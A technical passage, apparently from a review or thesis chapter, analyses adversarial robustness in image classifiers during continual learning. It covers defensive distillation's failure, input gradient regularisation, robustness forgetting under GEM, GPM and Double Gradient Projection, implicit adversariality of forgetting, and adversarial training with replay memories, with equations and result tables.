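Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried a penalty that needs no attack during training:

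$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)+\lambda\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(\theta,x,y)\|_2^2$$

Drucker and Le Cun introduced "double backpropagation" in 1992, which penalises the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The penalty keeps this gradient small at the training points, so a tiny change to a training image hardly affects the loss.

Ross and Doshi-Velez tested the penalty on two datasets of digits and one of letters. Networks trained with it resisted FGSM examples built against other models, and they generally did better than adversarially trained networks when perturbations exceeded the budget used for adversarial training. However, they looked vulnerable when the attacker used their own gradients. On house-number images, combining the penalty with adversarial training gave the best white-box robustness.

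### Defensive distillation and how it failed

Defensive distillation also aimed at small gradients. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, first train a network whose logits $z_i$ pass through a softmax with temperature $T$:

$$F_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

A high temperature makes the probabilities less extreme. These probabilities then replace the labels, and a second network $F^d$ of the same design trains on them at the same temperature, with the loss

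$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_x\sum_i F_i(x)\log F^d_i(x)$$

At test time, the temperature goes back to 1. Papernot and colleagues reported that the success rate of an attack that alters only a few pixels fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10. The gradients that attackers use shrank by a factor of up to $10^{30}$.

The defence lasted about eight months, until *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) showed in July 2016 that it mostly hid the gradients. A network trained at $T=100$ learns logits about a hundred times larger to compensate for their division by $T$. Once the temperature returns to 1, the network is so confident that its gradients nearly vanish, as in the earlier example of logits multiplied by 100. Carlini and Wagner divided the logits by $T$ before computing gradients, made two smaller changes to the attack,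 and got the distilled network to classify 96.4% of MNIST images as a wrong class of their choice. The same attack, though adapted to distilled networks, succeeded on 86% of images against an ordinary network.

On 19 July, Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defence also worked against FGSM. In August, Carlini and Wagner (2016) refuted defensive distillation more fully in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, which introduced the CW attack. They succeeded on 100% of the images they tried against distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the average ℓ∞ change needed to reach a random target class from 0.013 to 0.023, still below the usual budget of 8/255 (0.031). On MNIST, raising the temperature had no measurable effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found.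 Ross and Doshi-Velez found that FGSM had seemed to fail because the gradients had vanished, so on some datasets the "attacked" images were usually identical to the originals.

Ru and colleagues include distillation in their 2024 experiments as a well-known defence, even though they cite the August paper that broke it. Those runs can show how distillation affects forgetting on clean images, but they are a poor test of whether robustness lasts, because there was little robustness to lose.

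### Where the properties come apart

For very small changes, the three properties nearly coincide. The loss near an image is approximately

$$\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\approx\mathcal{L}(x)+\delta^\top\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)$$

and an attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ can raise this approximation by at most $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(x)\|_1$. Minimising the worst-case loss is then the same as minimising the clean loss plus a penalty on the input gradient. This is why Ru and colleagues describe adversarial training as smoothing input gradients implicitly, and why they treat it and input gradient regularisation as one class of defence.

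The approximation can fail badly at realistic budgets. For example, a two-class classifier might have one input $x$ and the score $s=1000\,(x-0.5)$, where a positive score means the correct class and the loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. At $x=0.52$, the score is 20 and the loss gradient is only about −0.000002. The approximation implies that lowering $x$ by 0.03 would raise the loss by about 0.00000006, but the score actually falls to −10, the loss rises to about 10, and the classifier misclassifies the input. The gradient is small at $x=0.52$ because the classifier is confident there. Distilled networks had the same problem.

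Papernot and colleagues objected in 2015 that double backpropagation constrains a network only very near its training examples. Results from Zhang and colleagues support this. When they applied Ross and Doshi-Velez's method to CIFAR-10, the network had 95.34% accuracy on clean images and 0% under a PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. They report only one result for the method, so a stronger penalty might have done better.

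A flat loss is also useless if the answers are wrong. A network that gives every image the same probabilities has a perfectly flat loss but only 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is why TRADES needs its first term. Answers can stay correct even when the loss isn't flat. If an attack lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.55 in a two-class problem, the loss rises from about 0.11 to 0.60, but the answer doesn't change. Such a network counts as robust, but a modest weight change could be enough to make the answer wrong.

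### Costs for sequential training

An ordinary training step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each PGD step adds one more of each. According to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, training with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as ordinary training. A continual learner has to run the attack on every batch of every task, including replayed images. Input gradient regularisation avoids the attack loop but has to differentiate through a gradient, and distillation trains two networks.

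Data is probably the harder problem. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained used 300 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, compared with the dataset's 50,000 real ones. A continual learner with a memory of 200 images has about 20 per class once it has seen all ten classes. In an early attempt at robust continual learning, Chen and colleagues got around the shortage by using a large pool of unlabelled images. Mi and colleagues note that the pool's main source, a collection of 80 million small images, has since been withdrawn over privacy violations.

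Robust networks are also less accurate on clean inputs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design. At 8/255, the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.47 on CIFAR-100. When only identical designs were compared, the losses were 7.92 and 13.96 points. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 suggests that the problem could worsen for class-incremental learners as they add classes. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a survey of eight families of defences, still lists the trade-off between robustness and accuracy among their limitations.

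Mądry and colleagues found that some small networks could learn a task with ordinary training but predicted the same class for every input when trained against PGD. A continual learner must also fit old tasks into the same weights.

### What joint training achieves

The table gives CIFAR-10 results, in per cent, for networks with access to all the data at once. The budget is 8/255 throughout.

| Network | Clean | Robust | Attack |
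|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training (Mi and colleagues) | 91.81 | 0.00 | PGD-20 |
| ResNet-18, adversarial training (Mi and colleagues) | 79.33 | 50.93 | PGD-20 |
| Average of 98 robust models (Bunzel) | 87.49 | 53.44 | AutoAttack |
| Most robust of the 98 (Bunzel) | 93.6 | 75.28 | AutoAttack |

Bunzel took the 98 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The comparison appeared in July 2026, but its newest models date from 2024. Progress has been slow. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, report a rise from 44% to 71% over six years, and the best model in Bunzel's comparison is only about four points above 71%.

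Perfect robust accuracy is probably the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation goes into training. In a small study, they estimated that people also correctly classify only about 90% of images attacked with AutoAttack, because the attack changes some images so much that the original label no longer fits.

The fairest comparison for a continual learner is with the adversarially trained ResNet-18. Mi and colleagues used the same architecture and dataset for their sequential experiments, so the gap between their results and 50.93% is mostly due to learning in sequence. The 75.28% comes from a much larger network and shows what the field can achieve without sequential learning.

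### No term for earlier tasks

All four losses average over the current batches, which in continual learning come from the current task. Let $\rho_{\text{old}}$ and $\rho_{\text{new}}$ be the adversarial training losses on an earlier task and the current one. A small step of size $\eta$ down the gradient of $\rho_{\text{new}}$ changes the old loss by about

$$\Delta\rho_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,\langle\nabla_\theta\rho_{\text{old}},\nabla_\theta\rho_{\text{new}}\rangle$$

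GEM checks this kind of inner product for the clean loss. Adversarial training alone has no such check, so the old loss rises whenever the two gradients conflict. The same is true of the other three losses and of interval bound propagation, which trains on a provable upper bound on the loss instead of using an attack.

Keeping the old predictions fixed doesn't guarantee robustness either. The two-input classifier from the previous section, with weights $(1,-2)$, gives the input $(0.6,\,0.2)$ a score of 0.2, and an attacker has to move both inputs by about 0.067 to flip the label. Suppose a later task changes the weights to $(2,-5)$. The score is still $1.2-1.0=0.2$, so a check on clean accuracy wouldn't detect the problem. But the absolute weights now add up to 7 instead of 3, so the input gradient of the score is larger and moving both inputs by about 0.029, less than half the earlier amount,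 flips the label.

Replay can supply the missing loss term for old tasks if training also uses adversarial versions of the stored images. Mi and colleagues start from a combination that leaves the min-max problem unchanged and draws examples from both the current task and the memory. This protects the old tasks only to the extent that a few stored images can represent them.

Robust accuracy on earlier tasks should therefore fall as new tasks arrive, sometimes while clean accuracy holds steady, unless a method explicitly preserves the relevant property on old data. The fall isn't inevitable, because tasks may share features and adversarial training on new images might keep the network reasonably flat around old ones too.

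## How weight updates erase robustness, and projection as a remedy

Robustness forgetting is the fall in robust accuracy on earlier tasks after training on later ones. It often accompanies ordinary forgetting, but it can also happen while clean accuracy stays the same.

### Losing robustness without losing accuracy

A linear model with two weights shows the difference. The model gives an input $x$ the score $w^\top x$ and answers correctly when the score is above zero. After the first task, its weights are (1, 0). A test input from that task is also (1, 0), so its score is 1. An attacker with a budget of $\varepsilon=0.3$ can lower the score by 0.3 times the sum of the absolute weights. This reduces the score to 0.7, so the answer is still correct.

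A later task changes the weights to (1, 3). The test input has a zero in its second position, so the new weight leaves its score at 1. But the absolute values of the weights now add up to 4, so the attacker can lower the score by 1.2, to −0.2. For comparison, the last row of the table shows ordinary forgetting, in which the later task changes the weights to (−1, 0).

| Weights | Clean score | Lowest score with ε = 0.3 |
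|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), after the first task | 1 | 0.7 |
| (1, 3), robustness forgetting | 1 | −0.2 |
| (−1, 0), ordinary forgetting | −1 | −1.3 |

With weights (−1, 0), the model is no more sensitive to attack than it was at the start, because the attacker can still move the score by only 0.3. It fails under attack because it already fails on the unaltered input. Robust accuracy can therefore fall because the model has become more sensitive to attack or because it misclassifies more unaltered inputs, and comparing it with clean accuracy helps to separate the two causes. If robust accuracy falls by 47 percentage points and clean accuracy by 12, the share of test images whose correct classification an attacker can flip has grown by 35 points.

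Low robust accuracy at the end of a sequence can also mean that the network was never robust. Khan and colleagues attacked undefended networks, which failed on current tasks as well as old ones, so they had little robustness to forget. The way to check is to look at accuracy on each task just after the network learned it. The average of these values follows from final average accuracy and backward transfer:

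$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}R_{j,j}=\text{ACC}-\frac{T-1}{T}\,\text{BWT}$$

### Ten tasks with input gradient regularisation

Ru and colleagues combined seven ways of training on tasks in sequence with input gradient regularisation, the penalty that keeps the loss from changing quickly around each training image. They trained a small fully connected network on ten Permuted MNIST tasks, with ten passes over each, and averaged the results over five runs.

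The table gives accuracies in per cent and backward transfer (BWT) in percentage points. PGD had a budget of 40/255 and AutoAttack 20/255. The values in the column "AutoAttack, after learning" were calculated from the published figures with the formula above, so they are accurate only to about half a point.

| Method | Clean, end | Clean BWT | PGD, end | AutoAttack, after learning | AutoAttack, end | AutoAttack BWT |
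|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 36.8 | −66 | 15.4 | 82 | 14.1 | −75 |
| SI | 36.9 | −67 | 16.5 | 83 | 14.3 | −76 |
| A-GEM | 48.4 | −54 | 19.7 | 76 | 14.1 | −69 |
| OGD | 46.8 | −57 | 24.1 | 85 | 19.7 | −72 |
| EWC | 84.9 | −12 | 43.1 | 82 | 39.4 | −47 |
| GEM | 96.4 | −1 | 75.5 | 78 | 12.1 | −73 |
| GPM | 97.2 | −1 | 72.9 | 80 | 70.4 | −11 |

Every method had an average robust accuracy of at least 76% just after learning each task, so the defence worked at first and later training caused the low final scores.

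Plain sequential training lost 66 points of clean accuracy and 75 points of robust accuracy, so most of its loss looks like ordinary forgetting. EWC lost only 12 points of clean accuracy but 47 points under AutoAttack. GEM was the most extreme case, forgetting almost nothing by the usual measure while its robust accuracy fell from about 78% to 12.1%. GPM's clean accuracy was less than one point above GEM's, but its robust accuracy was 58 points higher. Clean accuracy and clean backward transfer are therefore poor measures of how much robustness a network has kept.

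Results on Rotated MNIST were similar. GEM finished with 96.7% clean accuracy but 11.9% under AutoAttack, compared with 45.1% for EWC and 68.8% for GPM.

The difference between GEM and GPM probably comes from what each method protects. GEM checks that an update doesn't raise the loss on 200 stored images per task, but it doesn't constrain the loss around those images. GPM keeps a layer's response stable along the main directions of its old inputs. An image altered within the attack budget often lies partly along those directions, so some of GPM's protection carries over to it.

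Ru and colleagues also suggest that defences and methods against forgetting may interfere with each other. For example, EWC and input gradient regularisation both add penalties to the loss, and these can pull the weights in different directions. The evidence is mixed. On Permuted MNIST, SI did no better than plain sequential training, but EWC clearly did better. SI might have been too weak at the chosen setting, so showing interference would require comparing the same methods with and without a defence. GPM's clean accuracy fell faster with defensive distillation than with input gradient regularisation or adversarial training, which gives some further support for interference.

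### What the GEM result says about PGD

GEM's robust accuracy was 75.5% under PGD and 12.1% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack had half of PGD's perturbation budget, so every adversarial example it found was also within PGD's budget. GEM's true robust accuracy at PGD's budget of 40/255 is therefore at most 12.1%, and PGD missed adversarial examples for at least 63% of the test images.

A study that used only PGD would have ranked GEM above GPM, at 75.5% to 72.9%. FGSM gives the same order, at 72.8% to 65.7%, but GPM scores far higher than GEM under AutoAttack.

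The same formula gives GEM an average accuracy of about 84% under PGD and 78% under AutoAttack just after learning each task. By the end, this six-point gap had grown to 63 points. PGD was thus a tolerable test of freshly learned tasks but a very poor one after later updates, so an attack that is adequate for testing a defence on the first task may not be adequate after the tenth.

Gradient masking is the likely explanation, though Ru and colleagues report only the combined AutoAttack score, not which of its four attacks succeeded. Repeated checks against the same few stored images may have made the network very confident about old tasks, which can stall PGD but not attacks that use AutoAttack's other loss. *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* describes masking that appeared in adversarial training only in continual settings, and the 2025 version attributes it to the limited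 amount of stored data. GEM also depends on a small memory, but Ru and colleagues tested a different defence, so this evidence is only suggestive.

The PGD runs may also have used too few steps, which could explain GPM's lower score under FGSM. AutoAttack's scores are therefore more useful, although they come from smaller changes to the images.

### Keeping outputs and input gradients fixed

Ru and colleagues propose Double Gradient Projection (DGP), which builds on GPM. They reason that input gradient regularisation makes a network robust on the current task by keeping its input gradients small, and that this robustness should last if later updates leave both the network's outputs and its input gradients on old images unchanged.

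For the outputs, DGP uses the condition that GPM approximates. If the rows of $X^l$ are the inputs to layer $l$ for a set of old images, and a later task changes the layer's weights $W^l$ by $\Delta W^l$, the condition is

$$X^l\,\Delta W^l=0$$

If this output condition holds in the first layer, the second layer receives the same inputs as before. If it also holds in the second layer, the third layer receives the same inputs, and so on up to the final output, which is also unchanged.

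The output condition alone doesn't protect robustness. In the two-weight model, the old input is (1, 0) and the weight change is (0, 3). Their dot product is $1\times0+0\times3=0$, so the change that destroyed the model's robustness satisfies the condition exactly.

DGP therefore adds a condition on the gradients. Let $J^l=\partial x^l/\partial x$ be the matrix that describes how each input to layer $l$ responds to each pixel of the image $x$. The chain rule gives

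$$J^{l+1}=J^l\,W^l\,D^l$$

where $D^l$ is a diagonal matrix with the derivatives of the activation function, which the layer applies after multiplying by its weights. For the common ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero, each diagonal entry is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it isn't. The output condition keeps the same units active, so $D^l$ doesn't change on the old images. Changing the weights then adds only the term $J^l\,\Delta W^l\,D^l$, which vanishes if

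$$J^l\,\Delta W^l=0$$

This is the gradient condition. If both conditions hold in every layer, the network's outputs on the old images stay the same, and so do the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the pixels. The gradient of the loss also stays the same, because it depends only on the outputs, their derivatives and the labels.

### Why each task gets its own first layer

The gradient condition prevents the first layer's weights from changing at all. That layer's input is the image itself, so $J^1$, the derivative of the input with respect to the image, is the identity matrix, and the condition becomes $\Delta W^1=0$.

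The two-weight model has only one layer, so the gradient condition would block every change to it, including the harmful one to (1, 3). A deeper network could still learn in its later layers if the first one were frozen, but Ru and colleagues found that this seriously reduced the network's ability to learn later tasks. They instead gave each task its own first layer, trained without restrictions, and did the same for the methods they compared with DGP.

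As a result, the network needs each image's task label at test time to use the right first layer. Permuted and Rotated MNIST don't normally require task labels, since the classes are the same ten digits in every task. On Split-CIFAR100 and Split-miniImageNet, each task also has its own final classifier. DGP in this form is a task-incremental method.

On the digit datasets, giving each task its own first layer leaves few weights for projection to protect. Each first layer has 200,704 weights (784 pixels × 256 units), while the two shared layers have only 68,096 in total. After ten tasks, about 97% of all stored weights belong to single tasks, and projection protects only the other 3%. On Permuted MNIST, a new first layer could in principle reverse the shuffling of the pixels and leave the shared layers with nothing new to learn. The methods still differed greatly, so the shared layers mattered,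 but the results are weak evidence about a network that shares all of its layers.

In the Split-CIFAR100 network, the first layer is a small convolutional one with about 1,500 weights, so the tasks share much more there.

### From exact conditions to a usable update

Neither condition can hold exactly without leaving the network no room to learn. GPM and DGP therefore rely on an approximation from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a matrix as

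$$X^l=U\Lambda V^\top$$

The columns of $V$ are directions at right angles to one another. The diagonal entries of $\Lambda$, the singular values, measure how strongly the old inputs vary along each direction. Both methods keep only the $k$ strongest directions, with $k$ just large enough that

$$\left\|U_k\Lambda_kV_k^\top\right\|_F^2\ge\alpha\left\|X^l\right\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries and $\alpha$ is a threshold below 1. A higher threshold protects old tasks better but leaves less room for new ones. On the digit datasets, the output condition had thresholds of 0.95 to 0.99, depending on the layer.

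DGP then applies the same procedure to the matrix of gradients, with a threshold of 0.999 on the digit datasets. It collects both groups of directions as columns of one matrix $P^l$ per layer, after removing any overlap with directions that are already there. During later tasks, it replaces the ordinary weight gradient $G^l$ with

$$G^l\leftarrow G^l-P^l(P^l)^\top G^l$$

The projection subtracts the part of the gradient that lies along any stored direction. If the only stored direction is (1, 0), for example, a gradient of (2, 5) becomes (0, 5). The network then takes an ordinary training step with the remaining gradient.

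The gradient matrix is much larger than the matrix of inputs because it has one row for every pixel of every image, or 235,200 rows for 300 digit images. Ru and colleagues reduce it to 300 rows by summing the gradients over each image's pixels, which makes the SVD practical but weakens the condition. They call the result a "weak guarantee" because it stabilises only the sum of each output's derivatives, not each derivative separately.

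The sum of the derivatives measures how an output responds when every pixel becomes brighter by the same amount. An attacker can raise some pixels and lower others, so the network can become much easier to attack while the sum stays fixed. For example, if a linear model's weights change from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 3, −3), its score on the input (1, 0, 0) is still 1 and the weights still add up to 1. But the absolute weights now add up to 7, so an attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.3 can lower the score by 2.1, to −1.1. Before the change, the lowest possible score was 0.7.

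The theoretical argument therefore doesn't cover the version of DGP that produced the results, and only experiments support that version. Ru and colleagues recorded the input gradients of images from the first task and compared them with those after each later task. The gradients kept their direction better with DGP than with the other methods. The comparison used cosine similarity, which ignores a gradient's length, although length matters at least as much as direction for robustness. A gradient that became ten times larger in the same direction would count as unchanged.

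### Results of Double Gradient Projection

The table compares accuracy under AutoAttack after the last of ten tasks. The Split-miniImageNet numbers are from Krukowski and colleagues, who reprint Ru and colleagues' results. All methods used input gradient regularisation.

| Dataset | Budget | Plain sequential training | GPM | DGP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST | 20/255 | 14.1 | 70.4 | 81.6 |
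| Rotated MNIST | 20/255 | 14.1 | 68.8 | 81.6 |
| Split-CIFAR100 | 2/255 | 10.3 | 34.4 | 36.6 |
| Split-miniImageNet | 2/255 | 20.5 | 26.3 | 32.1 |

The gain is large on the digit datasets. On Permuted MNIST, DGP's robust accuracy on earlier tasks fell by one point, while GPM's fell by 11. DGP's lead over GEM and GPM on Permuted MNIST was even larger when the defence was adversarial training instead.

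On Split-CIFAR100, DGP beat GPM by only 2.2 points, and its robust accuracy on earlier tasks still fell by 12 points, compared with 13 for GPM. Both methods also learned new tasks less robustly because they restrict the updates. By the formula above, GPM averaged about 46% and DGP 47% under AutoAttack just after learning each task, while the other methods averaged 51% to 54%. DGP's 36.6% is a clear improvement over 10.3%, but most of the gain comes from GPM and little from the new gradient condition.

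Even the larger gains on digits don't show that stabilising gradients was the cause. On the MNIST and CIFAR datasets, DGP used the same thresholds as GPM for the output condition and then added more directions, so it always restricted the weights more. Some of its advantage may come from changing the network less. The right comparison would be a version of GPM that stores as many directions as DGP.

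The effect on clean accuracy for Split-CIFAR100 is also unclear. Krukowski and colleagues reprint Ru and colleagues' clean and FGSM results for that dataset with the labels swapped. Under the swapped labels, accuracy is no longer higher under FGSM than on clean images, as it was in the original results noted earlier. But Ru and colleagues write that DGP is slightly worse than GPM on clean images, which fits only the original labels.

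### Limits of storing directions

One limitation is the small attack budgets discussed earlier. DGP delays the loss of robustness under weak attacks, but there is no evidence yet that it preserves robustness at 8/255.

The room for new tasks also shrinks, because later updates can't use the stored directions and a layer with 256 inputs has only 256 directions at right angles to one another. When a layer runs out, Ru and colleagues apply another SVD to the stored directions and drop those with the smallest singular values. It is unclear what guides this choice, since the directions are all at right angles and have the same length, so their singular values should be equal. With the threshold for the digit datasets, the step would free only one direction out of 256.

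Krukowski and colleagues object that DGP has to store a large amount of gradient information for each task, which they consider impractical for large datasets and modern networks. They also see a privacy risk where old data is sensitive. The number of inputs to each layer limits how much DGP can store. For a layer with 2,048 inputs, the most of any shared classifier layer in the Split-CIFAR100 network, a full set of directions takes about 4.2 million numbers, as many as the weights between two layers of that size. But a network that reaches this limit cannot learn anything more, so the limit does little to answer the storage objection. The privacy concern is reasonable, although the stored directions summarise many images and reveal less than a replay memory would.

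### New-task training as an attack on the old weights

DGP treats forgetting as the result of weight updates in harmful directions. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* that updates do hit these directions, even though a high-dimensional network has so many directions that updates might be expected to miss the harmful ones most of the time. They argue that training on a new task works like an adversarial attack on the old one, except that it changes the weights instead of an image.

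Their argument starts from the shape of the old task's loss. At the end of the old task, the weights sit near a minimum, so small changes hardly affect the loss at first. What matters is how fast it curves upwards in each direction. The Hessian $H_1$, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives with respect to the weights, describes this curvature. A weight change $\Delta\theta$ raises the old loss by about

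$$\tfrac12\,\Delta\theta^\top H_1\,\Delta\theta$$

Most directions are nearly flat, and a few are very sharp. Peng and colleagues measure how strongly an update favours the sharp ones by comparing it with a random update of the same length:

$$\alpha(H_1,\Delta\theta)=d\cdot\frac{\Delta\theta^\top H_1\,\Delta\theta}{\operatorname{tr}(H_1)\,\|\Delta\theta\|_2^2}$$

Here $d$ is the number of weights and $\operatorname{tr}(H_1)$ is the sum of the curvatures in all directions. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the SVD threshold. A value of 1 means the update does as much damage as a random one does on average, and a value of 100 means it does about a hundred times as much. Suppose a network has 1,000 weights and only one sharp direction. A random update would put about a thousandth of its squared length in that direction. If the real update puts a tenth there, the alignment is 100.

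In the experiments, networks without any protection against forgetting learned two tasks in turn. One group learned the first two parts of CIFAR-100. Another learned image classification and then the sentiment of English sentences, two tasks with almost nothing in common. Across the experiments, nearly 10% of the update's squared length fell on the sharpest 0.06% of directions, compared with 0.06% for a random update. Alignment over the first 80 steps was around 1,000. Random weight changes of the same size caused almost no forgetting.

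### Where the alignment comes from

The alignment also appeared between images and text, so similar data can't fully explain it. Peng and colleagues trace it to the weights, the only thing that passes from one task to the next in their experiments. Training tends to produce low-rank weight matrices, which respond strongly to a few directions and weakly to the rest.

A small network shows how this causes alignment. It has one input and two hidden units without activation functions, and after the old task its output weights are 1 and 0.01. The new task's gradient for the weight leading into a hidden unit is proportional to that unit's output weight, so the update changes the first unit's incoming weight a hundred times as much as the second's. The old task's output is also a hundred times as sensitive to the first unit's incoming weight as to the second's. The largest change is therefore to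 the weight that most affects the old task's output, whatever the new data are.

The same thing happens in deeper networks. In a linear network, let $A_i$ be the product of all the weight matrices before layer $i$ and $B_i$ the product of all those after it. The new task's gradient for layer $i$ and the effect of a weight change on the old outputs are

$$G_i=A_i^\top X_2^\top E\,B_i^\top\qquad\qquad \Delta Y_1=X_1A_i\,\Delta W_i\,B_i$$

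where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the old and new inputs and $E$ is the derivative of the new loss with respect to the outputs. $A_i$ and $B_i$ appear in both expressions. If they favour a few directions, the gradient concentrates there, and the old outputs are most sensitive to changes there.

For linear networks, Peng and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the alignment at the first step of the new task:

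$$\alpha\gtrsim\frac{d}{2m\cdot\operatorname{erank}\!\left(\Sigma^{2(1-1/L)}\right)}$$

Here $m$ is the number of inputs, $L$ is the number of layers, and $\Sigma$ contains the singular values of the old task's input–output correlations. The effective rank, $\operatorname{erank}(A)=\operatorname{tr}(A)^2/\operatorname{tr}(A^2)$, is roughly the number of directions that carry most of the strength. With 784 inputs and ten equally strong directions, the bound is about 78 for a two-layer network. For a single layer, the bound is only 0.5, which implies no alignment, because no other layers channel the gradient. Experiments with linear networks on MNIST showed the same jump between one layer and two.

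The proof makes the strong assumptions that the old inputs have been rescaled to be uncorrelated and that the new task is a random rotation of the old one. It also covers only the first training step. Measurements on ordinary networks support the conclusion, but the paper acknowledges that why non-linear networks behave this way is still an open question.

### What projection fixes and what it misses

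Methods such as GPM remove the part of the gradient that lies along a layer's old inputs. This addresses $A_i$ in the formulas above, the layers before the one being updated. Peng and colleagues found that a related projection method reduced alignment from about 1,000 to about 100. This reduction explains why projection works, but an alignment of 100 is still far from random.

The remaining alignment comes from $B_i$, the layers after the one being updated. The problem is worst near the input, where there are few or no earlier layers for projection to correct and many later ones. DGP appears to have the same limitation, because in a linear network its matrix $J^l$ is the product of the earlier layers, so both of its conditions act on the input side.

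Peng and colleagues add a projection on the output side, called backGP. It stores the main directions of the old loss's gradients with respect to a layer's outputs, collects them in a matrix $Q_i$, and updates the layer with

$$G_i\leftarrow\left(I-P_iP_i^\top\right)G_i\left(I-Q_iQ_i^\top\right)$$

The table shows clean accuracies and backward transfer on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks, with GPM as the starting point. Spectral regularisation is a penalty that keeps a few directions from dominating the weight matrices, which makes new tasks easier to learn.

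| Method | After learning | End | BWT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 88.08 | 69.95 | −18.14 |
| GPM with spectral regularisation | 92.45 | 77.56 | −14.89 |
| GPM with spectral regularisation and backGP | 90.10 | 89.75 | −0.35 |

backGP removed nearly all of the remaining forgetting and cost about two points of accuracy on newly learned tasks. Alignment fell as well, while the length of the updates and the total curvature did not, which supports the proposed explanation. Each task had its own classifier in these experiments, and several groups of weights stayed frozen after the first task, so this too is evidence for the task-incremental setting only.

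These are all clean accuracies, and Peng and colleagues don't attack the networks' inputs. Combining backGP with DGP would be a natural next experiment. The combination might preserve more robustness, but it would leave even less room for new tasks.

### Attacks on weights and attacks on inputs

The comparison with adversarial attacks has limits. An attacker changes one input to cause an error and must keep the change within a set size. Training on a new task changes the weights used for every input, with no limit on the size of the change. Its only aim is to lower the new loss, and the damage to the old task is a side effect.

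More importantly, a model can lose robustness without losing clean accuracy. In the two-weight model, changing the weights from (1, 0) to (1, 3) does not affect the old task's clean loss, which has zero curvature in that direction. The alignment is therefore also zero, yet the change destroys the model's robustness. Implicit adversariality explains why clean accuracy falls so sharply, but explaining robustness forgetting would require measuring the curvature of the old task's loss under attack, which might have quite different sharp directions.

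Peng and colleagues also suggest a closer mathematical link. A repeated attack on an input multiplies the change by the Hessian at each step, which turns it towards the sharpest directions. This is power iteration, and the paper conjectures that the early steps of new-task training do the same. But the argument seems to have a sign problem. An attack climbs the loss, so each small step amplifies the gradient along directions that curve upwards, while training descends the loss and shrinks the gradient along those directions. On the loss $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the gradient by $1+\eta\lambda$ going up and $1-\eta\lambda$ going down. Alignment did rise during early training in some of the experiments, so something else may be responsible, such as large steps or directions that curve downwards.

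There is some evidence that making a model's outputs less sensitive to small input changes reduces ordinary forgetting. Liu and colleagues, who cite Ru and colleagues' finding that continual updates weaken robustness, trained a small set of added weights in the language model Llama 3.2 3B on six tasks in sequence. Training on small worst-case changes to the text embeddings reduced average forgetting from 3.42 to 2.70 points. This difference is small because each task had 200 test examples, so one answer on a classification task changes its score by half a point.

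## How adversarial training and a small replay memory hinder each other

Replay protects old tasks by continuing to train on a few of their images, without restricting the weight updates. The obvious way to make replay robust is to attack every image in a batch, new or stored, and train on the attacked images. In *Adversarial Robust Memory-Based Continual Learner* (2025), Mi and colleagues found that adversarial training made the network forget faster, and that the small memory left it far less robust than a network trained on all the tasks together.

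### What the combination costs

Mi and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on Split-CIFAR10 with 50 passes over each task, a perturbation budget of 8/255 and three random seeds. The table gives class-incremental results, with accuracies in per cent and robust accuracy measured under PGD-20. Forgetting is the average fall, in percentage points, from each earlier task's best clean accuracy to its final clean accuracy.

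| Method | Stored images | Training | Clean | Forgetting | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 0 | ordinary | 19.66 | 96.39 | 5.17 |
| Plain sequential training | 0 | adversarial | 19.34 | 91.93 | 15.65 |
| Experience replay | 200 | ordinary | 48.80 | 60.00 | 0.27 |
| Experience replay | 200 | adversarial | 28.18 | 80.58 | 17.86 |
| Experience replay | 5,120 | ordinary | 83.34 | 15.35 | 0.08 |
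| Experience replay | 5,120 | adversarial | 61.88 | 37.72 | 27.28 |
| Joint training | all | ordinary | 91.81 | – | 0.00 |
| Joint training | all | adversarial | 79.33 | – | 50.93 |

With 200 stored images, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0.27% to 17.86%, but clean accuracy fell by more than 20 points and forgetting rose by about as much. Without the stored images, adversarial training's robust accuracy was only 2.2 points lower.

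A memory of 5,120 images raised robust accuracy to 27.28%, a little over half of what joint training achieved. But it didn't reduce the extra forgetting caused by adversarial training, which was 20.6 points with 200 stored images and 22.4 points with 5,120. The figure for the smaller memory may understate the effect, because a network that already forgets 60 points has less accuracy left to lose. The relative loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training did shrink, from 42% with 200 stored images to 26% with 5,120 and 14% with joint training.

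The two methods interfered much less in the task-incremental setting. With 200 stored images, clean accuracy fell from 92.89% to 84.49% and forgetting rose from 5.00 to 10.23 points. The memory was also far more useful in this setting, raising robust accuracy from 27.71% to 44.30%, compared with 74.63% for joint training.

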